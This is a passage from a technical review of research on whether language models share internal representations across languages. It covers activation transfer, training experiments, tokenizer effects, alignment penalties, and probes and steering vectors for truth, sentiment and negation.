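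Chaining two rotations, from one model to a second and then to a third, worked almost as well as going directly, with a median of 99 percent of the direct success rate. One would expect this if all the models had roughly the same arrangement of facts and differed in orientation. In another test, the donor's activation enabled the second model to answer 18 percent of questions whose answers it had stored but couldn't normally recall. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the second model had the knowledge but represented the subject badly, though the donor's activation might also have carried part of the answer.

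These results make it more plausible that the German model received France and not just some country, but they don't establish it, because Cheng and colleagues' example prompts are in English and their models were probably trained on much of the same web text. The obvious next step is to apply their score to models of different languages, though the Goldfish models may be too small for this. Zhou and colleagues chose their lenient score partly because some of the models are much better at naming the capitals than others.

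### When transfer fails

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found much less transfer. He compared Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, in which tokens attend only to earlier tokens, with FLAN-T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to the tokens on both sides. He trained a small neural network to convert one model's activation for a question into another's. Among 20 test questions, the converted activation was closest to the second model's own activation for the same question 45 to 50 percent of the time for the three pairs without FLAN-T5. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the rate was 5 percent, the same as guessing.

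He then inserted the converted activation into a model given only the prompt "Answer:" and had it generate text. He counted a transfer as successful if the output was closer to the original question than to the other 19. Transfers from Qwen2 to Phi-3 succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted the activation for a different question. Transfers into Mistral never succeeded in either of the two pairs he tested. Activations had matched as well in those pairs as in the Qwen2 and Phi-3 pair, so he concludes that similarity doesn't reliably predict whether a transfer will work.

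That conclusion is reasonable and agrees with what Bogdanov and Huang found when they swapped features between languages. The claim that success depends on architecture has less support. Phi-3 and Mistral both generate text one token at a time, and the versions he used also differ in size and in whether their developers had trained them to follow instructions. Cárdenas Piepereit lists these differences and doesn't claim to know which matters. The single success is seven trials out of 30, with a corrected p-value of 0.047.

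Cheng and colleagues did transfer facts into Mistral-7B. Their lowest success rate, for transfers from Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral-7B, was still 34 percent. So the failures probably have more to do with the method. A single vector had to supply an entire question to a prompt with no other content, whereas in the capital experiments it only had to replace a country in a sentence that already called for a capital. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a trained neural network was also one of the maps that usually did worse than a rotation.

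Even the successful transfers conveyed only a vague idea of the question. For a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle, and for one about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore claims only that the activation had an effect, not that the transfer preserved its meaning.

Architecture may explain the failure with FLAN-T5, but the evidence comes from only one such model. The separate BERT models also attended in both directions, and rotations between them worked well. Any obstacle is therefore probably due to differences between kinds of model, not to two-way attention itself.

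### What separate models still have in common

A German model's training text may include some English, because web pages often mix languages. To check, Zhou and colleagues ran a language detector on 5,000 lines from each Goldfish training corpus. In the main non-English corpora, at most 0.1 percent of lines were English. For a model trained on 1,000 megabytes, that is about one megabyte, less than the total training text of the smallest Goldfish models. In Swahili, one of four languages with little online text that they also compared with English, the figure was 1.5 percent. The detector labels whole lines, so it can miss English phrases within lines it labels as German.

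Contamination of this sort also wouldn't fully explain the similarity. A German model whose training data included some English would still have its own coordinates, unrelated to the English model's, and the two models would still have to develop similarly shaped representations separately.

Translated documents are harder to rule out, because every line would pass the language check. If the German corpus contains translations of books or news reports that are also in the English corpus, the two models have partly learned from the same texts. The resulting similarity would still be real, but it would support the Platonic hypothesis less strongly. The BERT models have a similar problem, since Wikipedias in different languages cover many of the same subjects and some of their articles are translations. Removing translated documents from the training text, or using corpora chosen to cover different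 subjects, would help show how much of the similarity comes from shared texts.

The evidence is thinner for some languages than for others. Six of the nine main Goldfish languages are Indo-European. For Swahili, Tagalog, Uzbek and Amharic, similarity to English was also well above the shuffled control, but Zhou and colleagues tested these four only with CKA, not with rotations or patching. The patching experiments always started from English. Similarity grew with training data, so Zhou and colleagues expect it to keep growing in larger models, but they found few larger models that had really learned only one language.

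Artificial languages avoid several of these problems. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses languages generated by rules that turn abstract symbols into more concrete ones and finally into words. The languages share their upper rules but differ in their lower ones, somewhat as English and German can describe the same event with different words. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which abstract symbols produced the text so far, and at the upper levels these symbols are the same in every language. This suggests one reason separately trained models could converge without translated text. It would also fit the finding that models are more similar for languages with similar grammar, since such languages would share more rules.

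## Training experiments on when languages come to share representations

Translations tend to have more similar representations in larger models and for languages with more text online. Existing models and languages differ in too many ways at once for these correlations to reveal the cause, so some researchers have trained sets of models that differ in only one respect. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* showed that two networks trained separately on single languages can develop similarly shaped representations. But a network trained on two languages could still represent them separately, and training experiments can show when that happens.

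### Facts learned in one invented language

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 2 million parameters on facts about invented people, written in invented languages. Each language was a set of sentence frames made of random words. One language might state that Aaliyah Anderson was born in 1906 as "Aaliyah Anderson Ramoss recib 58 citizenship An 1965 verlassen 1906". The other language used different filler words but the same name and year.

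Every fact gave the place or year of someone's birth or death. Depending on the model, between 0 and 30 percent of the facts appeared in both languages, and the rest in only one. The researchers tested whether the models could complete the facts from this second group in the other language. All the models recalled more than 99 percent of facts in the original language, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

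To compare this with the models' activations, Blum and colleagues defined a unification score:

$$U = \operatorname{avg}_{f}\,\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X_f, Y_f)}{\mathrm{sim}(X_f, X_f)}$$

Here $X_f$ contains the activations for fact $f$ in the different frames of one language, $Y_f$ contains those in the other language, and "sim" is the average cosine similarity. They took the activations just before the answer. If the average is 0.8 within a language and 0.6 between languages, the score is 0.75. Across training runs, the score's correlation with accuracy in the other language was 0.97. This is the main evidence for their claim that facts transfer only when the representations are unified.

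The score doesn't compare different facts, so it can be high without any shared meaning. An untrained model scores about 1, because its activations vary no more between languages than within one. So when the researchers used the score to choose among versions of a model, they multiplied it by accuracy in the original language. The correlation also doesn't prove that unification causes transfer. Models trained on more facts in both languages had higher unification and better transfer, but the training text could have affected each separately. Changing the activations directly would be a better test of causation.

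### Why a model keeps languages apart

Blum and colleagues propose that a model's representations of different languages separate when it learns to tell the languages apart before it learns the facts. They identify two properties of a language that make this more likely. A language is informative if knowing a text's language helps to predict its content, and extractable if it is easy to recognize.

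We can measure informativeness as the mutual information between the language $L$ and the answer $A$:

$$I(L;A)=\sum_{l,a} p(l,a)\log_2\frac{p(l,a)}{p(l)\,p(a)}$$

Suppose half the people were born in Bern and half in Madrid. If both cities appear equally often in each language, knowing the language doesn't help predict the birthplace, and $I$ is 0. If 90 percent of the Bern births appear in one language and 90 percent of the Madrid births in the other, $I$ is 0.53 bits, and guessing from the language alone is right 90 percent of the time. Before a model has learned where each person was born, this guess reduces its errors, so training strengthens the features that distinguish the languages. Real text has the same imbalance, since Spanish cities appear more often in Spanish texts than in German ones.

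To test this, they started with data in which fewer than 10 percent of the facts appeared in both languages, and added new facts. In one version, the additions balanced how often each language mentioned each city or year. In another, the same facts went into whichever language already mentioned that city or year more often. Transfer was consistently worst with the uneven data. Balancing the mentions improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages.

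The experiments varied extractability, or how easily the model could tell which language a text was in, by changing the tokenizer. Normally each word was one token, so a single filler word revealed the language. Splitting the text into characters made the languages harder to tell apart, and transfer improved. Writing one language in capitals while keeping the character tokenizer made transfer worse again. Since the capitals didn't change the facts, this is good evidence that visible differences between languages can hinder sharing.

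This could explain why languages with their own script, such as Greek, often share less with other languages than their grammar would suggest. In four recent models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, answers to factual questions were more consistent with the English answers in languages whose tokens overlap more with English tokens, with an average correlation of 0.69. But token overlap explained less than 1 percent of the variation when the starting language was Japanese or Chinese, so it is not a general explanation.

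The invented languages are also much simpler than real ones. They have no grammar, and the answers are spelled the same in both, so a model never has to connect "London" with "Londres".

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a test with real languages. The researchers further trained an English model on Persian text from which they had removed every mention of the people and things they would ask about, so any knowledge it used to answer correctly in Persian had to come from its English training. When the wrong answer options were chosen to be plausible, they found very little transfer. The few facts that transferred were mostly general ones, and facts related to Persian culture transferred much less often. Persian uses a different script from English and shares almost no vocabulary with it, so the result fits the account of extractability. But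 the model also learned the languages one after the other, which could have kept their representations separate.

### Putting translations side by side

A model might represent translations similarly because its training text contained translations. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) tested this by training four models of 1.4 billion parameters, each on 200 billion tokens, about 80 percent English and 20 percent Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of each model's text. The two sentences in a pair appeared together, for example as an instruction to translate the English sentence, followed by the Finnish one.

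The amount of parallel text made almost no difference to the finished models. The clearest measure was a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in the English and Finnish activations along which translations have correlated values, then takes a weighted average of the correlations. Such measures fail for small samples, but Leino and Tiedemann used 20,000 pairs for activations of 2,048 numbers. In all four models, the average peaked at about 0.7 in the middle layers, far above its value for an untrained model and above its value for shuffled pairs.

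Cosine similarity was much harder to interpret. For translations, it rose steeply between layers 4 and 6, stayed high through the middle of the network and fell after layer 22. Unrelated English and Finnish sentences showed the same rise and fall, so high similarity in the middle layers isn't enough to show shared meaning. The models seem to move all sentences into a small region of the space, whatever the sentences mean.

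Subtracting the similarity of mismatched pairs, as Wu and colleagues did for English and Chinese, corrects for this. However, even the untrained Finnish–English model placed translations clearly closer together than unrelated sentences. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that this is because a sentence and its translation share some tokens, such as names. To show that training produced the difference between translations and mismatched pairs, researchers therefore also need an untrained model as a baseline.

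Parallel text may have had smaller effects. The model trained without it had 3,448 neurons that responded selectively to English, compared with about 3,200 in each of the others. But the number didn't keep falling as the share of parallel text rose, and there was only one model for each amount, so the difference could be due to chance. Parallel text may also have sped up sharing early in training. In one test, the researchers added a vector to the activations to make a model continue English stories in Finnish, and compared the results with continuations of the same stories in Finnish. During roughly the first fifth of training, the loss of coherence was smallest with 5 percent parallel text and largest with none. By the end of training, the loss had no clear relationship to the amount of parallel text.

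The training text of the model labelled 0 percent may still have included translations. To keep the subject matter similar, Leino and Tiedemann drew 5 percent of every model's text from the collection of sentence pairs, which could have put both sentences of a pair in separate places in the text. Web text in the two languages probably also contains some translations. The experiment therefore shows that translations don't need to appear side by side, but it doesn't show that translated material is unnecessary.

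This also makes the result compatible with the experiment on invented languages, where more parallel facts did improve transfer. A parallel fact in that experiment was one that appeared in both languages, not a pair of adjacent sentences. English and Finnish web pages already share many facts, so a few percent of explicit translations would add little.

### A better vocabulary for each language

The choice of tokenizer had a much larger effect. For *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu trained 39 models with 1 billion parameters each. They trained some on a single language (English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese) and others on English and one of the other four. They gave every tokenizer 64,000 entries but built each from text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. A tokenizer for 419 languages has few entries for German, so it splits German words into more pieces.

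They measured similarity with MEXA, a score that Kargaran and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is the share of sentences whose translation is a better match than any other candidate in either direction:

$$\mathrm{MEXA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left(S_{ii}>\max_{j\neq i}\{S_{ij},\,S_{ji}\}\right)$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between English sentence $i$ and German sentence $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. These invented similarities show how it works:

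| | Die Katze schläft. | Der Hund schläft. | Der Zug ist spät. |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is asleep. | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The dog is asleep. | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| The train is late. | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The cat and train sentences count as matches. The dog sentence doesn't, because it is closer to the German sentence about the cat (0.85) than to its own translation (0.82), so MEXA is 2/3. The train pair counts even though its cosine is lower than the dog pair's, because only the comparison with other sentences matters. A high cosine between all sentences, as in the Finnish–English models, therefore doesn't raise the score. If the similarities of 1,000 sentences were random, MEXA would be about 0.0005. However, MEXA still depends on position, so two languages with the same structure at different angles could score 0.

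With tokenizers for fewer languages, representations of translations generally became similar in earlier layers of the network. The effect appeared within the first 2 to 5 billion tokens of training and was still there at 30 billion. An exception was the similarity between English and Chinese, which fell when the number of languages went from five to two. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters already covers most Chinese text, so extra tokenizer entries help less.

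A tokenizer that splits a language's text into fewer pieces also lets a model read more text for the same number of tokens, which makes the model better overall. About three quarters of the effect on similarity remained after a statistical correction for model quality. The logit lens also showed correct answers to factual questions emerging in earlier layers, possibly because the first layers have fewer pieces to assemble into words.

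### Similarity without transfer

The "transfer" in the paper's title is the benefit that a model gets in one language from also training on another. Von Rad and colleagues compared a bilingual model with a model of the target language alone, after both had read the same amount of text in that language:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{L_{\text{mono}}-L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

$L$ is how badly a model predicts new text in the target language, so a positive transfer value means the other language helped. The transfer figures in the table are averages over the four language pairs.

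| Languages the tokenizer covers | First of 16 layers (0–15) where English–German MEXA reaches 0.90 | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Translations became similar three layers earlier in the English–German model, but transfer hardly changed. The differences between tokenizers were not statistically significant in either direction. The language pair mattered more than the tokenizer. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German, and made the models slightly worse at Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokenizer they used. Poor tokenization can't explain this disadvantage, because it persisted even with a good vocabulary. Script may explain it, but two languages with the Latin script and two without are too few to separate the effect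 of script from other differences between the languages.

The title makes the result sound broader than it is. In the later layers, similarity was high even with the 419-language tokenizer, so the experiment mostly changed how early similarity arose rather than whether it arose. The measure of transfer could also miss some benefits. Predicting Arabic text depends heavily on Arabic spelling and grammar, which a model can't learn from English, so a model that learned a few more facts from English might barely improve its average prediction.

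In a test of stored facts, models with two-language tokenizers did store more facts in the same neurons for both languages than models with the 419-language tokenizer. For facts that a model knew in both languages, von Rad and colleagues found the 100 neurons most important for the answer in each language. They then switched off one language's neurons and measured the damage in the other language, as a share of the damage from switching off that other language's own neurons. They corrected both measurements for the damage from switching off neurons important to a different fact. The share rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with the two-language tokenizer for French, and from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic, but it rose little for Chinese.

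This doesn't contradict the results with invented languages, because the two experiments tested different kinds of transfer. Blum and colleagues tested models on facts seen in only one language, while von Rad and colleagues tested how well models predict text in general. A model could get better at recalling such facts without visibly improving at predicting text. The tokenizer results also all come from a single training run per model, and the models are much smaller than those in wide use.

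### What a second language does to English

Sharing representations between languages could also change how a model represents a language it has already learned. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) compared English-only models with models that learned English and one other language. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, with Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German as the second language.

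They didn't compare translations. Instead, they asked whether English concepts had the same position in both kinds of model. For each pair of models, they fitted a Procrustes rotation on 3,000 common English words, then tested it on 1,000 other English concepts. They placed each concept along 50 contrasts, such as red against white or individualism against collectivism, and measured the disagreement for each contrast:

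$$D=\operatorname{avg}_{w}\,\bigl|\,x_w^{a}\cdot u^{a}-x_w^{b}\cdot u^{b}\,\bigr|$$

Here $x_w^a$ is the rotated vector for concept $w$ in model $a$, and $u^a$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from one end of the contrast to the other. For instance, a model that had also learned Chinese might place "wedding dress" further towards red than an English-only model. Two English-only models also disagree somewhat if they start from different random weights, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted that disagreement.

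| What they kept equal | Extra disagreement, same English documents | Extra disagreement, different English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

These are medians over the eight languages. All 32 comparisons gave a positive value. The disagreement was present from the first saved stage of training to the last. On average, it was largest in the middle layers, where translations also tend to be most similar. Therefore, neither the amount of English nor the choice of documents alone can explain the disagreement. However, no comparison could keep both the amount of English and the total amount of training equal, because the second language always takes up some of the training.

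The size of the effect depends on the measure. When the comparison used each concept's 25 nearest neighbours instead, disagreement within the models exceeded that between English-only runs by an average of just 0.015, compared with 0.029 for the tokens' starting vectors. This suggests that the second language shifts English concepts along particular directions but leaves most of their neighbours unchanged.

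Some concepts moved towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the model's second language. This would be the best evidence that the particular language matters, but each bilingual condition had only one model, so chance could account for some of these reversals. The experiments also didn't test whether the shifts affect what the models write. If the effect holds up in larger models, it would count against the idea that models simply attach other languages to a fixed English representation.

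### Training models to align translations

Researchers have also trained models to represent translations more similarly. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) first measured how well Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 could match translations among 35 languages. Matching was best in the middle layers, and languages that matched better also gained more from training on a task in another language. They then alternated between training on the task and training that pulled the middle-layer activations of translations together. This improved performance in languages for which they had no task data, and translations became more similar at every depth. The intervention is more direct evidence that alignment helps than the initial correlation, which could have had other causes, such as the amount of text in each language.

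In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token and assigns each a weight. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models Using MoE Routers*, Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026) aligned these weights across languages instead of the activations. Averaging the weights over a sentence shows how much the model used each expert. They argue that this works better than averaging activations, in which features of different tokens can cancel out.

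They added a penalty to ordinary training on text in the target language:

$$L = L_{\text{text}}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{avg}_{\ell}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\bar p^{(\ell)}_{\text{English}}\,\|\,\bar p^{(\ell)}_{\text{target}}\right)$$

Here $\bar p^{(\ell)}$ is the average use of the experts at layer $\ell$, the penalty is averaged over a range of middle layers, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If there were two experts and the English sentence used them 60 and 40 percent of the time, a Telugu translation that used them 20 and 80 percent of the time would have a penalty of 0.38 before multiplying by $\alpha$. A translation that used them equally would have a penalty of 0.02. The penalty adjusts only how the model processes the target language, so it always moves that language's use of the experts towards that of English.

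They tested this on four models with three or four languages each, using 200,000 training examples per language. Compared with the same training without the penalty, average benchmark scores rose for 13 of the 14 model-language combinations and were unchanged for the other. The mean gain was 0.9 points, and the largest was 2.1, for Kyrgyz in a Qwen3 model. The activations in the Qwen3 model also became more similar to the English ones.

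A penalty on the activations worked less well than the router penalty in the one model tested with both. It raised the Sinhala score from 26.1 to 26.3, compared with 26.8 for the router penalty, and lowered the Hungarian score from 37.4 to 36.9.

Bandarkar and colleagues regard the gains as causal evidence that alignment improves performance. The consistency across models supports this, but the gains could also come from making the model use the experts it uses for English, regardless of what the sentence means. A control that matched each Telugu sentence with an unrelated English one would separate these explanations. If it produced the same gain, shared meaning would not be the reason.

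Representations of different languages can also become more similar when training doesn't directly target similarity. In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded models of about 3 billion parameters for filling gaps in medical and cybersecurity texts. Some tasks mixed English with another language, such as a Korean passage with English answer options. On Korean cybersecurity questions, one model scored 61.5 percent after this training, compared with 58.5 percent after training on Korean tasks alone and 55.8 percent after training on separate English and Korean tasks. Park and colleagues also report that the model's internal representations of the languages were more similar. This similarity might have contributed to the higher scores, or the mixed tasks might have caused both.

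More similar representations aren't always better, because the right answer sometimes depends on the language. Someone who asks in Japanese when the school year starts probably expects the answer to be April, while someone who asks in English probably expects a month in late summer or autumn. A model that treated the two questions as identical would lose a useful clue about which answer to give. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) describes a trade-off between transfer and "cultural erasure". Bandarkar and colleagues cite it for the finding that stronger alignment can make a model lose knowledge specific to a language or culture.

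A penalty that pulls other languages towards English, but never English towards them, seems especially likely to have this drawback. Bandarkar and colleagues included two tests of local knowledge among their benchmarks, but the average over all the benchmarks could rise even if scores on those two fell. Anyone who trains for alignment would therefore need to check local knowledge separately.

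## Whether an explanation found in one language holds in another

When a model labels "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true, a researcher might explain the answer by pointing to an activation in the middle of the network on the "true" side of some direction. Most explanations of this kind come from experiments in English. If translations produce similar activations, the same explanation might cover the Arabic and Chinese versions of the sentence. This is the main reason to expect shared representations to help explain what models do.

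### From similar activations to better explanations

An explanation of a model's behaviour may refer to an internal state, such as an activation's position along a direction that separates true statements from false ones. If the same state occurs when the prompt is in another language, the explanation covers many more inputs and predicts behaviour in languages that nobody has tested. For example, pushing the activation for a true Arabic sentence towards "false" should make the model reject the sentence.

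Translation can also help show what the state represents. A direction that separates true English sentences from false ones might track some feature of the wording rather than truth. Translation changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning, so a state that depends on particular English words shouldn't recur in Arabic.

The parts of this argument need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What it needs |
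|---|---|
| An English probe works on French without any changes | Positional similarity, at least along the probe's direction |
| An English probe works on French after a rotation | Structural similarity |
| The state affects the French answer as it affects the English one | Interventions on French prompts |
| The state tracks meaning and not wording | Transfer between languages with little text in common, and controls for other things that translation preserves |

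The earlier example with the rotated French points shows why structural similarity isn't enough for a probe to work unchanged in another language. Suppose a probe separates sentences about sleeping from sentences about lateness by subtracting the second coordinate from the first.

| Sentence | English score | French score |
|---|---|---|
| The cat is asleep. | 3 | −5 |
| The dog is asleep. | 2 | −6 |
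| The train is late. | −3 | −5 |
| The bus is late. | −2 | −6 |

The probe works perfectly in English but is useless in French, even though CKA between the two languages is 1. Rotating the French points back by 90 degrees would make the probe work perfectly in French too.

Many studies of probes report AUROC, the chance that a random item of one kind scores higher than a random item of the other, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for the English scores here and 0.5, the level of guessing, for the French ones. AUROC doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount. If every French sentence scored 10 points more than its English original, their AUROC would also be 1, but a probe with a cutoff of 0 would put all four in the same class. A high AUROC in a new language therefore shows that the probe's direction works there, but not that its cutoff does.

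### Probes for truth and sentiment

In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question about a passage correctly. The training answers were all in English or all in Hindi, and the test used artificial Hinglish, made by replacing some of the content words in Hindi texts with English ones. The table shows AUROC on Hinglish for probes at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the answer.

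| Model | English probe, prompt | English probe, answer | Hindi probe, prompt | Hindi probe, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.991 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.876 | 0.934 | 0.943 | 0.964 |

All twelve scores are far above chance. Singh suggests that the Hindi probes do better because Hindi and Hinglish share a script and vocabulary. But the Hinglish questions were also versions of the same 2,242 Hindi questions, so the Hindi probes' training data covered most of the test material. The score of 0.991 for Mistral is especially uncertain, because at most 22 of that model's Hinglish answers, less than 1 percent, counted as correct.

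Another possible explanation is that the probes learned partly to distinguish short answers from long ones, because of how Singh labelled the answers. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer. If the reference is "1889" and the model writes "It opened in 1889", only one of its four words matches. The answer scores 0.4, below the cutoff of 0.5, so it is labelled wrong even though it is correct. The difference in length would carry over to Hinglish without any shared representation of truth.

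Testing a probe on translations controls well for wording but poorly for length. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes with classifiers that use only the words of a statement, and those classifiers are close to chance on most of the English collections it examines. If a classifier of this kind were trained in one language and tested in another with a different script, it would have almost no shared words to use, but a probe for length could still pass the same test.

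Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, looked for a direction that separates pleased messages from annoyed ones in Yoruba in AfroLlama, a model for African languages. At one layer, different samples of messages gave almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.943. But that direction had a cosine of 0.997 with the one that separates long messages from short ones, so it was really a direction for length.

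In *CrossHallu* (2026), Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman avoided the problem with word matching by having GPT-4o judge whether answers were correct. They tested six models on 772 questions in English and Arabic. Detectors trained in one language always did worse in the other, but the drop was smaller in broadly multilingual models such as Phi-4-mini and Aya than in models built mainly for Arabic. The detectors used the model's confidence and measures of how much the activations and attention changed between layers, rather than the activations themselves. Alansari and colleagues rescaled these measures separately in each language because the Arabic probabilities were systematically lower. A detector that needs this adjustment is evidence of similar patterns in the two languages, but not of positional similarity.

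For sentiment, the results depend heavily on the model. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used nine stories to derive a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotion. With the stories in Japanese, Arabic and Russian, the method did no better than chance in Qwen3-4B. In mT0-base, a much smaller multilingual model, it did better than the English baseline in all the languages tested. The paper attributes the Qwen3-4B result to an English bias in that model. This seems premature, since Alibaba designed Qwen3 for many languages, and translations predicted each other well in the 8-billion-parameter version.

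The same work compared the directions from different languages and found cosines of 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and 0.16 for English and French. A low cosine could come from estimation error rather than a difference in how a model represents emotion in the two languages, because each direction is estimated from a small sample. Said and colleagues measured this uncertainty by splitting their messages into two halves by topic and comparing the directions from each half. In four models, the average cosine between halves was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

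They also use a standard formula for the cosine to expect between two estimates of the same underlying direction, if their errors are independent:

$$h=\sqrt{g(r_A)\,g(r_B)},\qquad g(r)=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the cosines between halves. The formula was applied to texts from different sources in one language, but it works equally well for two languages. If $r_A$ is 0.8 for English and $r_B$ is 0.1 for Yoruba, $h$ is about 0.40. So even if a model represented sentiment along the same direction in both languages, the estimates would look quite different.

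A probe can be useful even when its direction is this unstable. In one model, the directions from the two Yoruba halves had a cosine of 0.10, yet a probe at the same layer classified 62.5 percent of new messages correctly. Probes in English and Yoruba could depend on different clues, so their success is weak evidence that the model has one sentiment state for both languages.

A probe may fail in a new language for reasons unrelated to translation. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes for subject–verb agreement in 17 languages. In four of them, the probe did no better than guessing even in the language it was trained on (38 percent accuracy for Hindi, 43 for Urdu, 49 for Turkish and 50 for Arabic), so it had nothing to transfer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple English statements had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions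 at layers 4 to 10, meaning they consistently classified true sentences as false. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement. A study that tested translations only in the early layers could therefore attribute to the new language a failure that also occurs within English.

How well a probe transfers may also depend on the language it was trained on. According to *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on English to detect grammatical sentences also worked in six other languages, including Japanese and Chinese, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well. This could mean that English is closer to the shared format, or that English probes are better because the models represent English grammar more clearly.

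### Adding an English "not" to a French sentence

A probe can recover information that the model does not use, so testing whether the model uses it requires changing the model's activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) added a truth direction to the activations of false statements. They scaled the direction so that adding it would shift the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. Their score is 0 if the addition has no effect, and 1 if the model then labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it labels true ones.

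Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, ran a similar test across languages, with negation instead of truth. The work comes from some of the same researchers as *Recurrence Is Not Enough*. They took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight", and averaged the difference in activations:

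$$d=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}}-h_i^{\text{pos}}\right)$$

They then had the model translate other sentences. While it processed each one, they added a multiple of $d$ to make the translation negative, or subtracted one to make it positive. A change counted as a success only if the translation was in the right language and otherwise kept its content. The next table shows the English direction's success rates on longer, more natural sentences, first for adding negation and then for removing it.

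| Model | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 95% / 99% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86% / 99% | 88% / 98% | 88% / 99% | 84% / 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% / 88% | 58% / 65% | 67% / 95% | 63% / 87% |

Random directions almost never worked. The researchers also applied the English direction, without adjusting it, to simple sentences in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, and it succeeded at least 85 percent of the time in all three models. If the argument is right, an explanation found in one language should predict results in untested ones, as it did here. In most of these tests the models translated into English, which might favour an English direction, but changing the target language made little difference.

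The direction seems to track more than the word "not". In 44 cases, a model translated a negated Chinese sentence without a separate negative word, using words such as "unwilling" or "rarely" instead. Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68 percent of these cases, producing words such as "want" or "often".

The languages' own directions for negation were only partly shared, with cosines between them from 0.48 to 0.82, but a partly shared direction can still have a large effect if enough of it is added. Suppose that the English and Vietnamese directions are equally long and have a cosine of 0.48. Adding four times the English direction, a typical strength in this experiment, moves the activation 1.92 lengths along the Vietnamese one, nearly twice the normal difference between a positive and a negative sentence. The success rates therefore don't show that negation has the same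 direction in all these languages. Llama's weaker results in Vietnamese show that the explanation also needs testing in each model.

### A vector that triggers translation

An explanation can also concern a task. Laiyk and colleagues call the shared translation signal that they built from attention heads a function vector, meaning an activation direction that makes a model perform a task without instructions or examples. Their method for choosing the heads starts from prompts with several word pairs, such as English words and their French translations. To break the task, they shuffle the French words so that the pairs no longer match. They then replace one attention head's output in the broken prompt with its average output $\bar a$ from the intact prompts, and measure the change in the probability of the right word $y$:

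$$\text{effect}=P(y\mid \text{broken prompt, head output}=\bar a)-P(y\mid \text{broken prompt})$$

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The researchers tested it on 120 new words in ten languages, in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2, the vector raised the probability of translating "password" as the Spanish "contraseña" by 21 percentage points and as the Chinese "密码" by half a point. It seems to make the model translate without fully specifying the language.

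Laiyk and colleagues also removed the vector's direction from the activations. Correct translations then fell in the model's ranking for several target languages, while accuracy on other tasks changed by at most 1 to 2 points. This makes it more likely that the model normally uses the direction when it translates. An explanation of how the model starts translating into French would therefore also cover part of what happens with Hindi. But a rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large improvement in these tests, even though the model would still not produce the word.

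### Unlearning a fact in one language

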